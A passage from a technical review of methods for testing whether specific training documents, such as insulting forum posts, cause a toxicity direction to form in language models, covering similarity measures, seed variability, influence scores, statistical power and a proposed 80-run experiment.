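A rotation can also miss a match that is not linear. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, distorted the activations of BERT, an early language model, with a known non-linear transformation. Four linear methods recovered the match with average errors between 0.14 and 1.09, compared with 0.006 for a small neural network. The comparison favoured the network, because the researchers had used the same kind of network to create the distortion. A more flexible alignment is also riskier for causal claims, because it may remove a difference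 that the data change caused.

### What can a whole-space comparison miss?

RSA and CKA compare all of a layer's activity at once, and toxicity may be a small part of it. Suppose the squared distance between a toxic and a neutral input is 100, of which the toxicity direction contributes 4. Without that direction, the distance falls by only 2 per cent, from 10 to 9.8, so a model with the direction and one without it would look almost identical.

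Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*. They had three chat models play 30 characters and tried to identify the character from the activations, either with a probe or by finding the most similar activations by cosine. The scores below are the chance of ranking a correct case above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5.

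| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine, all dimensions | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Cosine, ten dimensions taken from the probe | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Cosine, ten dimensions with the most variation | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

So the activations contained information about the character, but mostly outside the dimensions in which they varied most. Sun and colleagues compared activations within each model, not directions between models, but any method based on overall similarity could have the same weakness. The mismatch was much smaller when they classified the sentiment of single sentences, so it may matter more for toxicity in long conversations than in isolated posts.

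The choice of test inputs may matter more than the choice between RSA, CKA and rotation. Khaous and Wisniewski tested all three methods on 27 representations of speech, using the known acoustic arrangement of vowels as the standard. The methods ranked the representations in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, although agreement was weaker without the untrained models. The choice of English vowels had a large effect on the measured gap between trained models and simple acoustic features. That gap was 0.0545, but two random sets of five vowels gave gaps that differed by 0.146 on average. Using more vowels made no measurable difference to the average gap.

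They also found that merging 28 vowel categories into 12 raised weak models' scores most, which narrowed the gap between a strong model and its untrained counterparts from 0.317 to 0.224. These effect sizes may be specific to speech, but a toxicity test involves similar choices, such as how many of the inputs are insults, threats or slurs, and whether to pool those categories. The researcher should make these choices before training and report results for each category.

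Held-out separability is probably the best main measurement of whether a direction formed, because it tests this directly. Cosine similarity after alignment can then show whether the direction turned. RSA and CKA are more useful for checking whether the data change altered the layer's representations as a whole.

### How much do representations vary between seeds?

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured this in *PolyPythias*, a set of Pythia models in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size has ten runs, which differ in their initial weights and data order. The researchers fitted probes for seven properties, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic. Probe scores rose at about the same points in training and reached similar levels whatever the seed.

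This is reassuring for experiments that measure separability. But it doesn't show that different seeds produce the same directions, because van der Wal and colleagues compared the angles of probes only between consecutive checkpoints of one run. The models' answers to individual questions were less stable than the probe scores. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, models with different seeds scored about 0.5.

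Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters were outliers, with sudden spikes in the loss and drops in accuracy. Their weights began to look unusual long before their accuracy fell. If a researcher trains only one pair of models and one of them is unstable in this way, the comparison could be worthless. Dropping unstable runs afterwards is also risky, since the data change may have caused the instability. The researcher should set a rule for excluding pairs in advance and report the results with and without the excluded pairs.

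Rarer properties may vary more between seeds than the seven in *PolyPythias*. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of five PolyPythias runs at each model size. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the runs' predictions became less alike even though their losses kept falling. The larger models' predictions slowly became more alike again, but the smallest models' never did. Predictions of rare words differed most between seeds. A direction that depends on unusual insults could therefore be less stable than one for nouns and verbs.

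Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, trained five copies each of two sizes of BERT with different seeds. They ran tests of bias that compare the positions of sentences in activation space. One test compares sentences about mental and physical illness to see which lie closer to sentences about temporary things and which to sentences about permanent things. On some tests, one seed gave a significant association and another gave the opposite, although all copies of the same size performed almost equally well on ordinary tasks.

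The two studies are compatible because *PolyPythias* refitted a probe in each model, whereas the bias tests relied on the similarity of unmodified activations. Aribandi and colleagues also found that sentences about the concepts often failed to form separate clusters. When the classes barely separate, the difference between their averages is mostly noise, and its direction may easily reverse. It makes sense to check that each model has a usable direction before comparing angles.

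### Influence scores vary too

A document can rank highly for one seed but not for another, as in *f-INE* and the arithmetic models described earlier. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) planned for this in *Small edits, large models*, when they studied whether volunteers who add animal welfare information to Wikipedia affect language models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 118 passages from the volunteers' edits and 118 random Wikipedia passages, then calculated MAGIC scores by differentiating through the whole training run. They repeated this with five data orders.

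The result for the group was very stable. In all five runs, the ten most influential passages for questions about animal welfare came from the volunteers. For general questions about the same companies and people, only four to six of the top ten came from them, about as many as expected by chance. But the passages in the top ten varied between runs. Brazilek and colleagues named a passage only if it reached the top ten in at least three of the five runs. One passage reached it in four runs, and at least four others reached it in three.

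If each run had picked ten of the 118 volunteer passages at random, only about 0.6 passages would be expected to reach the top ten three or more times, so the named passages are unlikely to be there by luck alone. Repeating the calculation was also necessary because checks within each run could not reveal that the runs disagreed about individual passages. In every run, the MAGIC scores predicted the effect of removing groups of passages with a rank correlation of 1.00.

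The experiment provides limited evidence about cause. Its control passages were random, so it cannot separate the effect of the volunteers' wording from that of the topic, animal welfare. All five runs started from the same pretrained model, so the differences between them don't reflect variation from pretraining. The target was also the loss on questions rather than a direction.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues use distributional attribution to study how a document changes the whole range of models that different training runs could produce, rather than a single model. Besides the change in the mean, they measure the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the results of one set of runs would have to move to match those of the other.

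Comparing separability across seeds suits questions about whether documents formed a direction. Suppose every model trained with a set of documents has a separability of 0.70, while without the documents half the models reach 0.60 and half reach 0.80. The documents don't change the mean, but they make the outcome more predictable, so researchers should report the result of every run.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that tests that leave out one document give poor results because they are noisy rather than broken. In one experiment, predictions for single runs barely correlated with the results of retraining, but averages over many seeds correlated very well. In another, they used influence scores to choose 5,000 images to remove from an image classifier's training data. Choosing the images from scores averaged over ten seeds improved accuracy more than choosing them separately for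 each seed.

A researcher who chooses documents using one seed needs to test them on other seeds, because the highest scores are high partly by luck. If random noise and true differences between documents contribute equally to the variation in scores, the real effects of the top documents will on average be about half as far above the mean as their scores. Retraining with the same seed could reproduce some of the same luck. A better design uses one group of seeds to choose the documents and a separate group to measure the effect of removing them.

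### How many pairs of runs are enough?

Suppose that removing some documents lowers separability by 0.02 on average, and that separability varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. The researcher wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the 5 per cent level if the effect is real. The number of pairs needed is approximately

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\delta^2}$$

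where $\delta$ is the effect, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two runs in a pair. The correlation is high if seeds that give an unusually clear direction without the data change also do so with it.

| Correlation within pairs | Pairs needed | Models to train |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 98 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 |

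The formula slightly underestimates the number of pairs needed when samples are small, and with a correlation of 0.8 a standard paired test needs about 22. At the same correlation, the test would need about 55 pairs to detect the smaller gap of 0.012 that remained after matching on loss. With five pairs, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or larger.

A researcher can estimate the standard deviation without training any models by measuring toxicity in the ten *PolyPythias* runs of a suitable size. At 160 million parameters, the collection also includes runs that change only the initial weights or only the data order, which would help to show where the variation comes from. Estimating the correlation requires training some new pairs of models, and a handful will give only a rough value. More test inputs make each measurement more precise, but they cannot replace more seeds.

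### Which layer should the researcher measure?

Testing every layer of a 28-layer model gives the researcher 28 chances to find an effect. With 20 pairs and the numbers above, the average difference at each layer has a standard error of about 0.007. If the data change had no effect and the errors at different layers were independent, the largest apparent drop among the 28 layers would still average about 0.014. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar errors, so the actual average would be lower, but it could still be a large part of the 0.02 the researcher hopes to detect.

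Khaous and Wisniewski measured a related form of inflation, which arises because researchers often compare a deep model's best layer with a simple baseline that has only one layer. In their speech data, choosing the best layer accounted for 46 per cent of the reported advantage. The inflation was larger in a test with computer-generated images, where raw pixels did better than all three trained vision models when compared at matched depth. Taking the best layer from each of two runs of the same architecture is fairer because both have the same number of layers, but picking the layer where the runs differ most is not fairer.

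Measuring only one layer has its own danger, which also applies to the unchanged snake probes of Konz and colleagues. A data change may move a direction to another layer instead of removing it, as in these invented results for separability:

| Layer | Unchanged run | Changed run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 14 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 18 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

At layer 14, the direction seems considerably weaker, but there is no difference when each model is compared at its best layer. The full set of layers shows that the direction still forms but is now clearest later in the model. This shift is a real effect, and it could matter if the layers that use the direction come before layer 18.

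The researcher should choose one primary layer in advance, so that the main conclusion rests on a single test. This could be, for example, the layer where separability is highest in a few unchanged runs that are not part of the main experiment. The researcher should then calculate the sample size from the standard deviation at that layer, because some layers vary more than others. Ren and colleagues found that the early layers of BERT were generally more alike across seeds than the later ones. A graph of all the layers can show whether the direction moved.

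Any claim about another layer needs a correction for multiple tests. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of layers. With 28 layers, the threshold becomes 0.18 per cent, and the number of pairs needed in the example rises from 20 to about 39. The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when neighbouring layers give similar results.

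A permutation test can take the similarity between layers into account. The researcher calculates the difference between the two runs in each pair at every layer, reverses the signs for a random selection of pairs, and records the largest average difference at any layer, scaled by its standard error. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. Twenty pairs allow more than a million combinations of signs, but five allow only 32, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value with five pairs is 0.0625 and no effect could be significant at the 5 per cent level.

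## What experiment would establish the causal claim?

To show that particular documents helped form a direction, a researcher needs one experiment with four controls: rewritten twins, baselines at equal loss, fresh seeds and a layer chosen in advance. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are planning assumptions rather than results.

### A design with 80 training runs

Suppose we want to test whether insulting forum posts help form a toxicity direction in a language model with 160 million parameters. The training corpus has 3 billion tokens, mostly from encyclopedia articles and scientific papers, and includes about 2,000 insulting posts. Insults need to be rare for this test because, if the corpus had a million insulting posts, removing or changing 500 of them would probably not stop the rest from forming the direction.

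The researcher first trains one model, computes influence scores at several early checkpoints, and picks the 500 insulting posts with the highest scores. The experiment then uses 20 new seeds, because some scores will be high only by luck. For each seed, the researcher trains four models with the same initial weights and data order.

| Runs | Data change |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | None |
| Candidates | Twins without the insults replace the 500 chosen posts |
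| Matched control | Rewritten versions replace 500 complaints that contain no insults but resemble the chosen posts in length, source, loss and gradient size |
| Random control | Rewritten versions replace 500 random documents |

The same language model does all the rewriting. The main comparison is between the candidates and the matched control, because both lose 500 original complaints but only the candidates lose insults. The random control shows how much any rewriting of this size matters.

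Each run would take about 9 hours on one A100, a common data-centre chip, assuming it reaches 30 per cent of its peak speed. All 80 would take roughly 700 GPU-hours. Chen and colleagues used about 800 for all their experiments on attention heads.

Ten pilot runs on other seeds would be worth doing before the main experiment. Five would use unchanged data, and the other five would replace all 2,000 insulting posts with their twins, as a positive control. If the direction is just as clear in the second group, either the measurement cannot detect the loss of insults or the model can learn toxicity well enough from other text. In both cases, we would learn little from replacing 500 posts.

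This design does not test whether choosing posts by influence score works better than a simple search for insults. That would require a fifth set of runs in which twins replace 500 insulting posts that have low influence scores.

### What should the researcher fix beforehand?

Five choices could change the result, so the researcher should publish them before training starts:

- The measurement function is separability, defined here as the average probability that a newly fitted probe gives to the correct class on held-out inputs. Unlike accuracy, it changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so influence scores can use it too.
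- The primary layer is the one with the highest separability in the five unchanged pilot runs.
- Each run saves 25 checkpoints, most of them in the first tenth of training. The main comparison uses the last one.
- For loss matching, the baseline is the first point at which the unchanged run reaches the same held-out loss, measured once on general text and once on forum posts.
- The smallest effect of interest is 0.02. If separability fell by 0.10 in the positive control, this would be a fifth of the largest effect that removing insults can have.

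If results vary between seeds as much as in the earlier sample-size example, and the correlation within pairs is 0.8, 20 seeds give slightly less than 80 per cent power to detect an effect of this size.

*Learned, Then Lost* (2026), a study of how a single example affects pretraining, uses a similar structure, with four conditions and eight seeds. The study fixed its registered comparison, metric and statistical test before any of the 32 confirmatory runs existed. It registered the comparison as one between true and false text, but after the result was known, described it as one between attested and fabricated text. The test is still valid because nobody could have chosen it to suit the outcome, but the interpretation is less secure. This is a good reason to write down in advance what each outcome would show, as well as how to measure it.

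The study also kept only five checkpoints per run, so it could compare the models' weights at only those points. The proposed design would keep 25 checkpoints from each of 80 runs. At two bytes per parameter, these would take about 640 gigabytes, which is feasible to store.

### What would each outcome show?

| Result for the candidates | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Weaker direction at equal steps, but not at equal loss | The insults strengthen the direction over a fixed amount of training, perhaps only by speeding up learning in general |
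| Weaker direction at equal steps and at equal loss | The insults contribute to the direction beyond their effect on general progress |
| Weaker direction early in training, but not at the end | The insults make the direction form sooner, but the final direction does not depend on them |
| Weaker direction at one layer only | The insults affect that layer, and the direction may have moved rather than weakened |
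| Direction as weak as in the matched control | Rewriting complaints weakens the direction, with or without insults |
| No detectable difference from any control | Any effect is probably small, or the experiment was too imprecise to tell |

The first outcome is unlikely if the researcher matches on general text. If the 500 posts average 1,000 tokens each, they make up less than 0.02 per cent of the tokens, so replacing them should hardly change the loss on general text, though the loss on forum posts could change more.

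The fifth outcome requires comparing the candidates directly with the matched control. Suppose that, relative to the unchanged runs, separability is 0.018 lower for the candidates and 0.010 lower for the matched control. If each drop has a standard error of 0.007, the first is statistically significant and the second is not. But the difference between them is only 0.008, which could easily be chance.

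None of these results would show that the posts were necessary. To show that, separability would have to be close to 0.5 without them. The design also does not test whether the posts are sufficient.

### How to read a null result

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment lacked the power to detect it. The confidence interval helps distinguish the two. If the interval for the drop in separability runs from −0.012 to 0.017, the data are hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.02 or more. If it runs from −0.005 to 0.025, zero and 0.02 are both plausible, so the experiment has not settled whether there is an effect.

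Showing that an effect is negligible takes more runs than detecting one. With 20 seeds, the interval extends about 0.015 on each side of the estimate. Even if the true effect were zero, the whole interval would lie between −0.02 and 0.02 only a little more than half the time. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 28 seeds, or 112 runs.

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, follow this practice in a study of instruction tuning, which trains a model on example tasks and answers. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on two kinds of task in separate blocks and changed only which block came last. They estimated their minimum detectable effect at about 1.97 percentage points with three seeds per order. When an interval included zero, they called the result unresolved rather than evidence of no effect.

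A result that leaves open whether an effect exists can still rule out a specific prediction of its size. Siboni and Rostami had recorded a rule for predicting the effect of order from the estimated benefit of each task. For one pair of tasks, the rule gives an effect of 4.2 points, but the measured effect was −0.05 points, with an interval from −1.82 to 1.72. Order may still have a small effect, but the result contradicts the rule.

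A single minimum detectable effect can also give a false sense of precision. With three seeds, each interval depends on a very rough estimate of the noise, and the intervals in this experiment ranged from ±0.6 to ±7.5 points. The researcher should therefore report the interval for every comparison.

The negative controls need checking too. Siboni and Rostami recorded three pairs of tasks as placebos before measuring how much each task helped. Two of the pairs combined tasks with very different effects, so they were not valid placebos. In the toxicity experiment, a pilot could check that the complaints in the matched control are free of insults.

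### Testing the first-order method itself

A drop in separability would support the claim about the posts, but it would be weak evidence about the accuracy of influence scores, because one group of documents tests only one prediction. To test the scores, the researcher needs perhaps ten groups with predicted effects ranging from clearly negative to clearly positive.

If twin $z_i'$ replaces document $z_i$, the first-order prediction for group $g$ is

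$$\hat\Delta_g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in g}\big[I_m(z_i') - I_m(z_i)\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of training documents. The twin needs a score as well, because the model learns from it. The researcher then makes each replacement on several seeds, averages the observed change $\Delta_g$, and fits a line:

$$\Delta_g = a + b\,\hat\Delta_g + \text{error}_g$$

A slope $b$ of 1 and an intercept $a$ of 0 mean the predictions have the right size on average. A slope of 0.5 means real effects are half as large as predicted, and a slope near zero means the predictions are useless. A negative slope means the method tends to get the sign of the effect wrong, which could come from a missing minus sign in the code or from later training that reverses the documents' early effect. A slope well above 1 suggests that the documents are redundant. For example, removing all ten of the identical documents discussed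 earlier would give a slope of about 11.

The intercept captures any effect common to all the replacements, such as the effect of rewriting. If every group is compared with the same unchanged runs, it also captures chance variation in those runs.

With 20 seeds, noise alone would move each observed average by about 0.007, so some scatter around the line is inevitable. If the points lie much further from the line than that, the method's predictions are wrong for particular groups, even if they are right on average. Noise in the predictions also flattens the slope, so an otherwise perfect method could have a slope well below 1.

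The averages matter because results can vary widely from one retrained model to another. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) tested attribution in image generators by removing clusters of training images. Retraining with different seeds identified the same most influential cluster only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8.33 per cent by chance. The study therefore also scored the attribution methods against effects averaged over seeds.

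The retraining must also match what the score estimates. The one-step and re-optimisation rankings that Li and colleagues compared were nearly unrelated, but rankings based on one update step and on five were almost identical, with rank correlations of 0.957 and 0.970 in two comparisons. If re-optimisation scores poorly predict the results of a few steps of retraining, the mismatch might reflect the choice of test more than the quality of the scores.

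Siboni and Rostami give a good example of such a regression, although their predictions came from a linear model fitted to earlier training runs rather than influence functions. They predicted how accuracy on one task would change if they trained on a selected mixture of other tasks instead of all of them equally, and recorded the predictions before running the tests. Across eight comparisons, the slope was 1.054 and the average error was 2.31 percentage points, compared with 6.20 for predicting no change.

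Their baselines show why no single metric is enough to judge the predictions. One baseline predicted the same gain every time, chosen after seeing the results, and had a slope of 1.037 but an average error of 4.80 points. Another used only the number of tasks in the mixture. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the results, even though it predicted a loss in all eight comparisons and six were gains. There were also only eight comparisons, and two large effects dominated the correlations.

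Success with one kind of data change does not guarantee success with another. The same estimates of how tasks affect one another did much worse at predicting the effect of training order. Of seven recorded predictions, three succeeded, three were unresolved and one had the wrong sign. All three successes involved the same pair of tasks in models of different sizes.

### Can an experiment test a single document?

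The effect of one document is usually much smaller than the variation between runs. Suppose the 500 posts together change separability by 0.02 and contribute equally. Each post then accounts for 0.00004, and detecting that would take about five million pairs of runs.

A document's effect on its own predictability is much easier to measure, but still hard to detect in individual cases. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, one exposure had an average effect of 0.0221 nats per token, smaller than the standard deviation of 0.0309 across matched pairs. When they compared the new model with the control run to identify injected documents, they caught only 3.8 per cent of them at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent on held-out documents. Yet 13 matched pairs were enough to detect the average effect with 80 per cent power.

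Researchers study groups of documents, or add copies of a document to make its effect larger. For example, a researcher might train on 0, 1, 4 and 16 copies and plot the measurement against the number of copies, which gives a dose-response curve. If the effect grows steadily with the number of copies, it is less likely to be an accident in one set of runs. A straight line means that the copies' effects add up, a curve that flattens suggests that additional copies are redundant, and a sudden jump suggests that the model needs a minimum number of exposures.

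For a direction, even 16 copies of one post may not be enough. If the effects added up, the example above would still need about 19,000 pairs of runs. Copying all 500 posts makes more sense. The candidate and unchanged runs already provide doses 0 and 1, so only doses 4 and 16 need new runs. The runs with extra copies need controls with the same number of copies of the twins, because repetition itself can affect a model.

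For the arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues injected, the curve is nearly straight:

| Copies | Gain in log-likelihood (nats per token) | Injected papers identified, with 1 per cent false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

With 16 copies, the gain was 0.3281. Dividing by 16 gives 0.0205, which is 12 per cent below the measured effect of a single copy. In this case, a larger dose would have given a fairly good estimate of the effect of one exposure. The percentages are less certain because there were only about 100 pairs at each dose above one.

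The same calculation could be badly wrong for a direction. In the example with identical documents, 16 copies raise $w$ from zero to 0.941, an average of 0.059 each. But the first copy raises it by 0.5, and the eleventh by only 0.008. The effect of one natural exposure depends on how much similar text is already in the corpus, and a curve that starts from zero does not measure that.

Copies are also less varied than natural documents. A model trained on the same insult 16 times may memorise its wording and learn little about insults in general. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when they added text to speed up the formation of an induction head. Synthetic text generated from templates worked better than natural text up to 50,000 samples, but natural text worked better at 100,000, which they attribute to the limited variety of the templates. Spreading natural samples through training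 also worked better than inserting them all together, so the effect of copies depends on their spacing as well as their number.

### Cheaper substitutes for full retraining

Four substitutes take less compute than retraining the model of interest from scratch. The table ranks them by how much they can show about the way a direction formed in that model.

| Substitute | Strongest claim it supports |
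|---|---|
| Restart from a checkpoint and train to the end | Documents after the checkpoint changed the final direction |
| Retrain for a short window | Documents in the window sped up or delayed formation |
| Train a smaller model from scratch | Documents contributed to the direction in the smaller model |
| Fine-tune the finished model | Documents can strengthen an existing direction or recruit it for new behaviour |

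Restarting training from a checkpoint works best when the checkpoint comes before the direction forms and includes the optimiser's state. One fewer run is needed if the developer's original run can serve as the control, as in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues. A restart cannot test the influence of documents used before the checkpoint, which is a serious limitation for directions that form within the first 1 per cent of pretraining.

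Retraining over a short window takes even less compute. Nadkarni and colleagues retrained OLMo 2 models for only 500 steps at 1 billion parameters and 150 steps at 7 billion, with three to five repeats of each condition. Those repeats measure hardware noise, not variation between seeds. A short window also can't show whether an effect lasts. The attention heads that Chen and colleagues delayed, for example, eventually caught up. Public checkpoints may also be too far apart. Chen and colleagues had to train their own Pythia models to save enough checkpoints during the formation window.

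Training a smaller model from scratch allows the complete 80-run design, and the conclusion about that model can be just as strong. Extending the conclusion to a larger model is less certain, though the direction of an effect may transfer better than its size. Siboni and Rostami used their 32-billion-parameter model to choose task mixtures, and these beat the equal mixture in 11 of 12 comparisons on smaller models. For one task, however, the predicted gain was 9.92 points, while the actual gain was 5.04 in the smallest model and 10.61 in one with 4 billion parameters. These results only indirectly support predicting from small models to large ones in pretraining, because they concern fine-tuning and run from large models to small ones. Nadkarni and colleagues found a larger gap between model sizes. Adding relevant documents raised accuracy on one set of exam questions by 7.8 points in the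 1-billion-parameter model and by 40.1 in the 7-billion-parameter model, though they added the documents at different stages of training.

Fine-tuning takes the least compute for a large model. Siboni and Rostami needed about 0.91 GPU-hours per run to fine-tune their 32-billion-parameter model, so 80 runs would take about 73 GPU-hours. But if the finished model already has the direction, fine-tuning it cannot show which documents formed that direction.
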